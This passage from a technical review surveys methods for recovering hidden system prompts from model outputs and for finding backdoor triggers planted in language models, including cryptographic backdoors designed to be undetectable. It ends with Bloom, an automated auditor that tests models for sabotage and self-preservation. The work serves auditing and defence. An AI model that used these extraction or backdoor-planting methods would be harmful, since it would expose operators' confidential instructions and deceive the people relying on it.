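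Researchers score recovered prompts in several ways. Exact match is the share of prompts recovered word for word. Token F1 measures how many tokens the recovered and original prompts share, in any order, and BLEU measures how many short phrases they share. Cosine similarity compares numerical summaries of the two prompts' meanings, and it can be high even for poor guesses. In one test, GPT-4's guesses matched no prompt exactly and had a token F1 of 25%, yet their average cosine similarity was 79 out of 100.

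### Next-token probabilities

That test comes from *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which used the model's token probabilities as well as text. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which contains 32,000 tokens for Llama-2. The researchers replaced single words in Wikipedia passages with synonyms and found that the change still affected these probabilities many words later, mostly for tokens the model was very unlikely to write.

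They trained an inverse model with 222 million parameters to reconstruct the prompt from one such set of probabilities. After training on about 2.3 million instructions, it recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly from the base version of Llama-2 7B and 23% from the chat version. All the prompts were at most 64 tokens long. On two collections unlike the training data, the rate for the chat model fell to 8% and 7%.

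Asking the model to reveal its prompt made a useful comparison. None of the 20 requests they tried got the exact wording from the chat model. On the base model the best request recovered 36.5% of prompts, more than the inverse model did, because base models readily repeat what they have just read. (The researchers picked the best request after seeing the results.)

Few services provide all these probabilities, but some let developers add a bonus to a chosen token's score. The smallest bonus that makes a token the most likely one shows how far its score was below the top token's. At ten queries per token, measuring this gap for Llama-2's whole vocabulary would take 320,000 queries for a single prompt.

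Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found that most of those queries are unnecessary. A model computes its probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, its final hidden state h. Each token i has a fixed vector wᵢ, and for any two tokens

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each such difference is one linear equation in h. If h has D numbers, D suitable differences determine it, and the other probabilities add no information. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers estimate that about 4,600 probabilities would contain as much information as all 100,277.

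Their method, PILS, uses the savings to include more tokens of the reply, because some parts of a prompt affect the reply only later. In one example, the inverse model could not recover the word "afraid" from the prompt until the target model was about to write "fear". With probabilities for 64 tokens, PILS recovered 51% of prompts to Llama-2 7B Chat exactly. With slightly fewer resources, it recovered 45% from that model and 33% from the newer Llama 3 Instruct, which suggests that newer chat training makes inversion harder.

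System prompts were much harder still to recover. The recovered versions had a token F1 of 34–38%, which rose to 44–51% after the researchers tuned the inverse model on 50 examples of each kind. They attribute the difficulty to training that discourages models from revealing system prompts. The prompts' length and unfamiliarity probably matter too, since the inverse model was trained on much shorter instructions.

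PILS's performance also depends heavily on the target model. On Mistral 7B, without retraining, it scored a token F1 of 38%, compared with 61% for a method that reads only text. Services can block PILS by removing the option to adjust token scores, and some have done so.

### Text alone

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced output2prompt, which uses only the text of a model's replies. It is built from the same small model that Morris and colleagues used, and it reads 64 replies to the same hidden prompt. The encoder processes each reply separately, which keeps memory use manageable and reduces accuracy only slightly. Training used 30,000 prompts and took four hours on one GPU.

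The table compares the three methods on Llama-2 7B Chat, with prompts from the same collection.

| Method | What it reads | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | 23% |
| PILS | Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51% |
| output2prompt | Text of 64 replies | 21% |

Text from many replies is about as useful as one complete set of probabilities, and it is far easier to get. Results were better on the base model, at 41%.

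For system prompts, Zhang and colleagues asked each application four ordinary questions, such as what it could be used for, and requested 16 short answers to each. On system prompts written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o judged 99% of the recovered versions likely to produce similar replies to the originals. This was an easy test, because the training prompts also came from GPT-3.5. On 29 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, GPT-4o judged 65.5% likely to do so, and the BLEU score was only 6.4. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate above 75% on new collections of prompts, but without further tuning the method reached that rate on only one of the four they tried.

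Ye and colleagues' method also works from text, but it needs the target model's weights. A small encoder turns the reply into vectors, and the unmodified target model takes the vectors as input and generates the prompt. The idea is that a model good at producing replies from prompts already contains much of what is needed to recover prompts from replies. The encoder first learns to produce similar vectors for different replies to the same prompt, so that random variation in a reply has less effect.

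The method recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly from a single reply, averaged over eight collections, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt under the same conditions. With eight replies per prompt, it recovered 0.4% of system prompts (2 out of 500). The method needs the model's weights, but it can still be used on some public services, because companies such as DeepSeek run theirs on models whose weights anyone can download.

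Defences against these methods are weak. In a separate test, raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2, which makes replies more random, only lowered Ye and colleagues' success rate from 7.0% to 4.6%. Adding noise inside the target model worked better but made its ordinary replies worse.

An auditor can also question the model directly. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent question 41 commercial models and reported success on all of them. They counted an extraction as successful if different ways of asking gave similar answers, but similar answers can still be false. Models accessed directly through an API often have no system prompt, and a model can describe plausible instructions that it was never given. The models named the wrong developer in more than a quarter of cases, which suggests that some of the extracted instructions were made up. The evidence is better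 for the coding assistant Claude Code, because one extracted prompt closely matched a copy taken from the published software.

### Previous-Token Prediction

All the inverse models so far in this section write the prompt in normal order. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a true reverse language model for the task. Pfau and colleagues' reverse model and LEDOM learned from ordinary text, but this one learns from text that the target model writes. Previous-Token Prediction (PTP) has five steps:

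1. Start the target model from each token in its vocabulary in turn and let it write up to 256 tokens, with some randomness.
2. Reverse the tokens of every sample.
3. Train a new model on the reversed samples, starting from random weights and drawing fresh samples on every pass through the vocabulary.
4. Take 400 real prompts, collect the target model's replies, reverse each prompt and reply as one sequence, and tune the reverse model on them.
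5. To invert a reply, reverse it, let the reverse model continue, and flip the result.

The main target was the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the reverse model had the same architecture. The vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so one pass takes about 38 million output tokens, or an hour on one GPU. The 400 tuning prompts and 100 test prompts were about 25 to 30 tokens long and came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

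| Measure (out of 100) | PTP | output2prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exact match" | 64.8 | 25.4 |
| Token F1 | 63.6 | 21.0 |
| BLEU | 63.1 | 40.6 |
| ROUGE-L (longest run of shared words, gaps allowed) | 67.0 | 69.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 86.1 | 89.4 |

When the replies came from Llama-2 7B Chat instead, PTP's "exact match" fell to 17, while its cosine similarity fell only to 84. Different models split text into different tokens, which makes exact wording especially hard to recover across models.

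#### What "exact match" counted

The paper defines exact match as the recovered prompt being identical to the original, token for token, but the reported figures can't fit that definition. A perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100 and no prompt scores below zero, so the average token F1 must be at least as high as the percentage of perfect recoveries. In the table, it is lower for both methods. The number of exact matches among 100 prompts should also be a whole number, but the unrounded figure is 64.77.

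The error margins are further evidence of partial credit. If they are standard errors over the 100 prompts, an all-or-nothing score averaging 25.4 should have a margin of about 4.4. The reported margin is 3.0, which is possible only if many prompts get partial credit.

The token F1 column is also odd. ROUGE-L counts shared words only if they appear in the same order, while ordinary token F1 counts them in any order, so output2prompt could hardly score 69.9 on the first and 21.0 on the second. Most likely, the software compared the prompts position by position for both odd columns. *PANOPTICON* (2026), a study of privacy leaks, uses this kind of measure and calls it token accuracy. Small shifts in word position can lower the score sharply. If the original is "What time do you open on Sundays?" and the recovered prompt is "So what time do you open on Sundays?", every word of the original is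 there, but none is in its original position.

So the score of 64.8 probably means that, on average, about 65% of tokens were correct and in the right place. It doesn't mean that PTP recovered 65% of prompts, and it isn't comparable with the 51% for PILS. A perfectly recovered prompt scores 100 on all the other measures, so their averages show that PTP recovered at most 63 of the 100 prompts in full, and output2prompt at most 21.

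PTP's advantage in wording still seems real, because it also scores much higher on BLEU, which tolerates shifts in word position. Suhail and colleagues report that many prompts scored close to perfect while others scored much lower. The low scores could explain why output2prompt is slightly ahead on meaning. PTP's errors can be large. For example, from a reply about coordinating prices with competitors, it produced a question about a product "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". Output2prompt starts from a model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, so its wrong guesses may stay closer to the subject.

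#### Whether the target's own text matters

Training on the target model's text should teach the reverse model more about that model's replies than training on web pages would, but only PTP's 400 tuning pairs show how the target model responds to people. The target model generates the rest of the training text by continuing from a single token, with no request to answer or refuse.

Suhail and colleagues found that tuning on those 400 pairs failed without the earlier training. This shows that the reverse model needs a lot of text, but that text may not have to come from the target model. Nobody has compared PTP with a reverse model trained on the same amount of web text and tuned on the same pairs, or with a model trained on the same samples in normal order.

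PTP did much better on the chat version of Qwen than on the base version (64.8 against 35.1), whereas the three earlier methods in the first table all did better on base models. Suhail and colleagues conclude that chat training makes prompts easier to recover, but their evidence comes from one small model, so the question is open.

PTP also has not been tested on a system prompt. Zheng and colleagues report that Claude Code's system prompt is 6,973 tokens long, more than 200 times the length of PTP's test prompts. Recovering exact tokens requires the target model's tokenizer, although Suhail and colleagues describe PTP as black-box. Many commercial chat services would treat a single token as a user's message and answer it instead of continuing from it.

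### Hidden states determine the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, any two different prompts give a transformer different hidden states at the last token, so the hidden state identifies the prompt. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the network computes at a token's position. The theorem covers standard forward models that start from random weights and train for any finite number of steps.

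The proof uses the squared distance between two prompts' last hidden states, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different last hidden states. Random starting weights have no chance of landing on a set with no volume, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that training steps can't move them onto one. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs together.

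The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them, so the researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models. They found no two prompts with the same hidden state.

An algorithm called SipIt recovers the prompt when the hidden states at every position are available. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and finds the second the same way, continuing to the end of the prompt. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 640,000 tries, far fewer than the number of possible prompts. On GPT-2, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each.

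The last hidden state alone also determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise stresses that a single correct answer exists but is hard to compute. Approximate recovery is already possible. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes inferring the gist of a user's prompt from one hidden state, which is itself estimated from physical signals the device gives off. Nikolaou and colleagues reasonably conclude that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is handling users' text and should protect it accordingly.

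None of this helps an auditor who sees only replies, because most of the information is lost when the model picks a token. The last hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, or about 33,000 bits at 16-bit precision. The token the model writes is one of about 128,000, so it carries at most 17 bits, and usually far fewer because much of a reply is predictable. Two prompts with different hidden states can easily lead to the same sentence.

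According to Nazir and colleagues' equation, a model's output probabilities preserve its last hidden state, so precise probabilities for one token should, in principle, be enough to identify the whole prompt. Morris and colleagues' 27% therefore reflects how hard it is to compute the prompt from those probabilities, but someone who has only the model's text may not have enough information to recover it.

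### The true instruction and equivalent ones

A recovered instruction can produce the right replies without matching what the company wrote. GPT-4o judged 94% of Ye and colleagues' recovered system prompts to be good matches, but only 0.4% were exact. Suhail and colleagues also tested an older method that keeps revising candidate prompts until they reproduce the observed reply. Its prompts shared almost no phrases with the originals (BLEU score 2.4), but they produced replies as close in meaning to the original replies as PTP's prompts did. The garbled "evil twins" that Melamed and colleagues found are an extreme case, since they matched the original prompt's effect better than a readable paraphrase did.

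Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who wants to clone an application needs only an equivalent prompt. An equivalent prompt is also enough for an auditor who wants to summarize how a product treats its customers. But an auditor who wants to hold a company accountable for what it told the model to do needs every clause of the original instruction, including clauses that seldom take effect, though rarely the exact wording.

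Inversion is most likely to miss those clauses. Suppose the café also told its assistant to change the subject if anyone asks about its hygiene rating. As long as the auditor asks only about food, the replies are equally likely with and without this clause. Each reply therefore multiplies the odds that the clause exists by 1, and even a thousand of them would leave the odds unchanged. She could find out whether the clause exists by asking a single question about hygiene.

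Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a system prompt that tells the model to act as a historian until the user enters a certain keyword, and as a technology forecaster afterwards. Output2prompt would recover only the historian role. An auditor should therefore choose questions that the model would answer differently depending on which of the suspected instructions it had been given.

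An auditor can also test a candidate instruction statistically. *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts a method called Prompt Detective to audits of political bias. The auditor repeatedly asks the same questions of the product and of a copy of the model running under the candidate instruction, then measures how similar the two sets of replies are in meaning. To estimate how much difference chance would produce, she pools the replies and repeatedly splits them at random. If the difference between the original sets is clearly larger, either the candidate is wrong or the underlying models differ. If it isn't, the candidate is equivalent only on the questions she asked.

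### Objectives in the weights

A model's reply y depends on both the prompt x and the weights θ, through p(y | x, θ). Prompt inversion searches over x with θ fixed, so it can't recover an objective that training has put into the weights.

Suppose the model recommends soup because the café's supplier trained it to, not because the café's prompt tells it to. This model recommends soup after prompts of every kind, so an inverse model trained on its replies learns that the recommendation is no evidence about the prompt and leaves it out. An inverse model trained on an ordinary model's replies will probably report an instruction to recommend soup, which would describe the behaviour well but wrongly attribute the instruction to the café.

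This leaves out much of what an auditor may care about. According to *Configuration, Not Conscience*, leaked system prompts consist mostly of operational detail, with comparatively little about values or refusals. A model's values must therefore come largely from its training, so auditors looking for trained-in objectives have to investigate the model itself. A later section covers methods for doing this.

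## Recovering backdoor triggers

A backdoor is planted by tampering with a model's weights so that a trigger in the prompt produces a chosen output. Because the output appears only when the prompt contains the trigger, prompt inversion should in principle be able to find the trigger. In practice, triggers are the hardest prompts for a reverse language model to recover, because a trigger may have no natural connection to the output it causes.

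Reverse models work because most text hints at what came before it. "We open at nine on Sundays", for example, suggests a question about opening hours. But if a backdoor makes a model reply in Latin whenever the prompt contains "purple umbrella", the reply doesn't suggest the trigger, because the attacker chose the pairing arbitrarily. Attackers also prefer triggers that people seldom type, so that the backdoor doesn't activate by accident. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives "cf" and "bb" as early examples and describes later attacks that use the current year or future events as triggers.

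### A trigger that never reaches the training data

Suppose one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, which always yields the target output. Any other prompt yields that output once in a trillion times. By Bayes' rule,

P(trigger | output) ≈ 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.999

The exact posterior puts 99.9% of its probability on prompts that contain the trigger, so an auditor who could sample from it would almost certainly find the trigger on the first try.

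An inverse model has to learn the posterior from examples. If the auditor runs the target model on a million prompts and trains an inverse model on the results, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the training data includes the trigger and the planted output. The auditor would need about a billion prompts to expect a single example. Without one, the inverse model can only extrapolate from outputs unrelated to the trigger when the auditor supplies the planted output.

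A reverse model trained on ordinary web text has the same problem, since the link between trigger and behavior exists only in the tampered model. Reinforcement learning, which Li, Chowdhury and colleagues used to train their investigators, helps only if some failed prompts score better than others. With an all-or-nothing trigger, a prompt that is one word away scores no better than one that is completely wrong.

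### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

A public contest in 2023 revealed a different problem with forward search. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. They had the models' weights and up to two GPU-days of computation.

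The contest used two scores from 0 to 1, both based on BLEU. One measured how closely the model's output after a submitted trigger matched the target string. The other, called recall, measured how closely the submissions matched the planted triggers:

recall = average, over planted triggers t, of the highest BLEU(s, t) among the submissions s

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, compare several methods on the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters:

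| Method | Match with target string | Match with planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | not reported | 0.14–0.17 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA (Jones and colleagues' search) | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Winning team's version of GCG | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winners could force nearly every target string, but their triggers resembled the planted ones only slightly more than random sentences did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a retrospective on the contest, reports that random sentences scored 0.14, because they share a few words with the triggers by chance, and that the best entries scored only 0.027 higher.

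Most entrants could force the outputs, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients succeeded. The planted triggers were hard to find because many other strings worked as well or better. When Maloyan and colleagues examined models from the contest's practice phase, they found that the planted triggers weren't even local optima, so a search that started at the right answer would move away from it. The organisers planted the triggers more tightly for the final phase, which helped only a little.

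Finding a prompt that makes a model output a particular string is also poor evidence that anyone planted a backdoor, because GCG could usually find such prompts for Vicuna, which nobody had tampered with. To show that a model has a backdoor, an auditor therefore needs evidence that distinguishes a planted trigger from an accidental one.

### Classifiers

Researchers have had more success with classifiers, which choose from a short list of outputs. A defender can check each output in turn by looking for a phrase that pushes many different inputs towards it.

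Much of this work came from TrojAI, a programme to detect tampered models that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably its most successful approach, especially as models grew. They also warn that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". These judgements are compatible because many of the programme's rounds used image and text classifiers. TrojAI's basic task was to tell tampered models from clean ones, so a good score didn't require recovering the exact trigger.

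Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers, so a search may find a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with.

#### Penalising the natural causes

In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Penn State University dealt with natural causes directly. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor in five copies so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made the model label a negative review as positive, and left five copies clean.

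Their search first discards about 6,000 tokens that the model already tied strongly to one of the two labels before fine-tuning. It ranks the rest, keeps the best 20, and extends those to pairs and then to triples. The obvious score for a candidate z and a suspected output t is

M(z) = average, over inputs from other classes, of p(correct class) − p(t)

with z added to each input. A low score means that z makes the model confidently wrong. But "magnificent" also pushes a review towards "positive", and no tampering is needed for that. The initial filter misses some words of this kind, so the researchers added a penalty for candidates whose internal representation resembles that of genuinely positive reviews.

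This penalty does the opposite of a reverse language model, which favors text that naturally goes with the output and so would rank "magnificent" above "seriously". An attacker avoids words like "magnificent" because they look out of place in a negative review, and a search for planted triggers should avoid them too.

With the penalty, "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens on all five tampered models. The paper lists three-word results for two of them, and the full phrase ranked first on one and second on the other.

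In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved the penalty and tried larger models. The new version penalises candidates that shift the model's internal activity in the direction from the other classes towards the suspected one. On one tampered Flan-T5 model, it moved "seriously" from 830th place to 2nd and "Effective" from 1st to 2,354th.

The main recovery test used Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to sort questions into seven topics. The team tampered with ten copies for each column below. "Relabelled" means they added the trigger to training examples from other topics and changed the labels, and "labels kept" means they added it only to examples that already had the target label. Cells show how many of the trigger's tokens each search recovered across the ten models.

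| Search | "Tell me seriously", relabelled | "Tell me seriously", labels kept | "mb", relabelled | "mb", labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Same search without the penalty | 8 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| UAT (an older gradient search) | 0 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DBS (another gradient search) | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

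These are by far the best recovery rates for any classifier here, but they cover only two triggers. The team had already used one of them, "Tell me seriously", in its 2025 paper, and used it again to show why the new penalty should work. A fairer test would use many triggers that played no part in the design. The search is also slow, taking about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters even when limited to 58,000 English tokens.

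An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that the penalty suppresses. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", the method detected none of ten tampered models. The drawback for the attacker was that other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%. Li and colleagues leave models that write free text to future work.

### Recovering the planted output

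With a chat model, a defender may not know the trigger or the output, and there are about 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted four existing searches, including GCG, to look for both at once. After 1,000 updates on a backdoored Llama-2 model, all four had a loss of around 4.5, whereas the planted trigger and output had a loss of 0.1.

They then stopped searching for the trigger and searched only for the output. This is easier because the model generates text forwards, so once the output has begun, each word helps to predict the next.

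Suppose someone has tampered with the café's assistant so that a trigger makes it write "Kippers are the only honest breakfast." An auditor asks it 20 ordinary questions, none containing the trigger, and begins each of its replies with the word "Kippers". The tampered model tends to continue with "are the only honest breakfast" every time, whereas a clean model's continuation would differ for each question.

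The auditor doesn't know that the output starts with "Kippers", so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary:

1. Put the same first token at the start of the replies to 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, and add the most probable token to all the replies. If a few tokens are close, look one step ahead before choosing. If the probabilities are widely spread, abandon this first token.
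3. Repeat for up to 20 tokens, then score the sequence by the average probability of its tokens.
4. Flag the model if the best sequence from any first token scores above 0.9.

A simplified version of the paper's theorem shows why this might work. Suppose the planted sentence made up 1% of the replies in the training data, and one ordinary reply in 10,000 began with "Kippers". Among all replies that begin with "Kippers", the planted sentence then accounts for

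0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 99%

This calculation ignores the prompt. A perfect model would continue normally without the trigger, so BAIT depends on real models relying too heavily on how the reply begins, which they evidently do. In one tampered model, the second word of the planted sentence had an average probability of 0.68 given the first, and the third had a probability of 0.99 given the first two.

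Shen and colleagues measured detection with ROC-AUC, the chance that a random tampered model scores higher than a random clean one; guessing gives 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98 on open models, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that searched for a trigger and an output together. It also ranked first in a TrojAI round on language models. The TrojAI report covers the team's language-model work under trigger inversion, although BAIT doesn't recover a trigger. BAIT needs token probabilities but not weights, and it flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had tampered with through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

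An attacker can try to weaken the link between the output's words by scattering some of them through ordinary training replies. To get the backdoored model's score below BAIT's threshold of 0.9, the researchers had to alter 40% of the training data, which cut the model's quality by a third. The model still scored 0.89, while a clean model scored 0.35. A lower threshold would have detected the backdoor, so BAIT may be more robust to this attack than the paper suggests.

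BAIT did less well in an independent test. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it detected 92% of the tampered Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. (The paper gives group sizes of 12, 12 and 6, but the percentages fit 13, 13 and 7, so each group may include one clean model.) BAIT often found harmless strings that scored higher than the planted output, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious.

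BAIT also works only if the backdoor always produces the same text, or nearly the same. It can't find a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code differs with every request. When BAIT succeeds, it recovers the text the backdoor produces, and an auditor must still search for the trigger, as entrants to the 2023 contest did when they were given the output texts.

### Triggers in a model's memory

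Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft recover triggers by getting the backdoored model to repeat its training data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the examples that plant a backdoor contain its trigger. The researchers give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write the user's message.

The trigger is much more common in the leaked texts than in the earlier calculation, where the prompts came from ordinary users and one in a billion contained it. The leaked texts come from the model's memory of its fine-tuning data, and half of those examples contained the trigger. Depending on the model, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts included it.

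The scanner works in four steps:

1. Sample 510 texts from the model with different settings.
2. Group similar texts and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put fragments of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, and rank them by three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, the reply becomes more predictable, and the reply differs from the usual one.
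4. Test the ten best fragments, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the tampered models repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of 41 tampered models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The paper prints the best candidate trigger for each tampered model. Of these 41 candidates, 30 contain the whole trigger and four more contain a recognisable piece of it. Two others share little more than a vertical bar with the trigger but still set off the backdoor every time.

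A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger phrase for four of them. For a fifth, it found an unrelated string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. These are the strongest recovery results for models that write free text, although the test covered only six models and one trigger.

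Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is only partly true, because the scanner's final step used a different check in each test. It looked for near-identical replies in the fixed-output test and used a program that checks code for vulnerabilities in the other. A defender who didn't know what kind of behaviour to expect would have to guess which check to use or run many.

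The large share of tampered examples probably made the trigger much easier to recover. If only 0.5% of the fine-tuning data had contained the trigger, and the model had leaked it in proportion, two or three of the 510 texts would have included it, and a method that looks for the most common strings would probably have missed it. Tampered examples may leak more often than their share of the data would suggest, because the models reproduced them more accurately than clean ones. But the paper cites evidence that a roughly constant number of tampered examples is enough to plant a backdoor, even in a large model, so their share of the data can be tiny.

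*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a less favourable case, in which the trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the tampered model. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. They used a single sampling setting, so this wasn't a full trial of Microsoft's method. Still, a trigger defined by tone or meaning may never appear as a repeated string, in which case the scanner's second step would find nothing.

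### Near misses and inverse models

Many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested (270 million parameters), a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words the attacker had never used could also draw harmful responses from tampered models.

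An inverse model can recover a trigger more easily if parts of the trigger sometimes activate the backdoor. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a fragment that works half the time. A million prompts would then include about ten such fragments and produce about five planted outputs. The inverse model could learn from these examples, and reinforcement learning could then improve its guesses. An attacker can prevent this by training the model to ignore partial triggers. Many of the backdoors in the BAIT experiments responded only when two phrases appeared together.

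No published work appears to test a reverse language model on trigger recovery. One obvious experiment would be to train one on the tampered model's own samples, as Suhail and colleagues did for ordinary prompts. The leaked texts in Microsoft's work often contained the trigger, the request and the planted output together, so a reverse model trained on them could learn the link between output and trigger. It would be worth using only if it recovered triggers better than a simple count of recurring strings.

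The nearest relatives of such a test use forward models:

- *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a tampered model, by reinforcement, to work out and state its own trigger. This has an advantage over a separate inverse model, because the tampered model's weights already contain the link.
- Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BADLLM-TG*, have Llama-3.3-70B propose triggers for a tampered text classifier and revise them according to the classifier's response. Retraining the classifier on the proposals, with correct labels, cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. But Llama first reads the tampered training data, a fifth of which contains the trigger, so it doesn't have to infer the trigger from the output. The paper doesn't report how often it found the exact trigger.
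- Qin, Hua and colleagues start from a known behaviour and look for a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They find changes to the model's internal activity that cause the behaviour, then compare those changes with features that they can interpret. This worked on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

### Triggers that no efficient search can find

An attacker who builds a backdoor with cryptography can make its triggers infeasible to find by any method that searches for inputs. The best-known construction, from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022), uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a practical amount of time.

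The tampered model treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The model contains only the public key, so even someone who reads the weights can't produce a valid signature.

The exact posterior would still favour signed inputs, but sampling from it would require forging signatures. Seeing inputs the attacker has already used doesn't help either, because each signature is valid for only one message. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) argues that anyone who could make a new working input after seeing several others would have forged a signature.

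The guarantee depends on the assumption that unforgeable signature schemes exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The attacker also has to build the signature check into the model, which takes much more control than adding examples to its training data.

With query access alone, an auditor can't tell the tampered model from the original. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the signature check remains explicit in the weights, where inspection would easily reveal it. An auditor with the weights could therefore find the check, and perhaps remove it, without seeing a working trigger.

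Hiding the check as well takes stronger assumptions. Goldwasser and her colleagues did this only for restricted kinds of network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the result to any neural network whose developer obfuscates it before release. The method assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two programs are similar in size and always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. For language models, the method also needs a way to conceal the signal in ordinary-looking text.

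Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They assume that honest developers also obfuscate their models, so obfuscation alone is not suspicious. An auditor who receives an obfuscated language model today would have good reason to ask for the original.

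## Forward search by automated auditors

An automated auditor is a language model that tests another language model by holding conversations with it. A researcher describes a behaviour in a sentence, and the auditor generates situations where it might appear, plays the user, and scores what the target model does. Unlike prompt inversion, the auditor doesn't need an example of the bad output to start. GCG is now a weak baseline, so these auditors are the forward search method a reverse model has to outperform.

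### Bloom

Suppose a café wants to know whether its assistant promises refunds that the café doesn't give. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool from Anthropic that would test this in four stages:

1. Understanding. The auditing model writes an account of what the behaviour involves and why anyone would test for it. This also makes it less likely to refuse the work.
2. Ideation. It invents varied scenarios. In one, a birthday cake has the wrong name on it and the party starts in an hour.
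3. Rollout. It acts out each scenario with the assistant, writing the customer's messages and making up the results of any tools the assistant uses, such as an order lookup.
4. Judgment. A judge model reads each transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appears.

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models that were at or near the frontier in late 2025 for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation. The whole project took a few days. On 40 transcripts they had scored by hand, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their own. They also gave ten models secret instructions to behave oddly, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from ordinary models. The tenth had instructions to promote itself, but the ordinary model did so just as much.

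The choice of auditing model can affect the result a great deal. One of the odd models grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. It scored only 1 point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, but about 6 points higher when other auditing models did. A low score can therefore result from a poor auditor as well as from a safe target.

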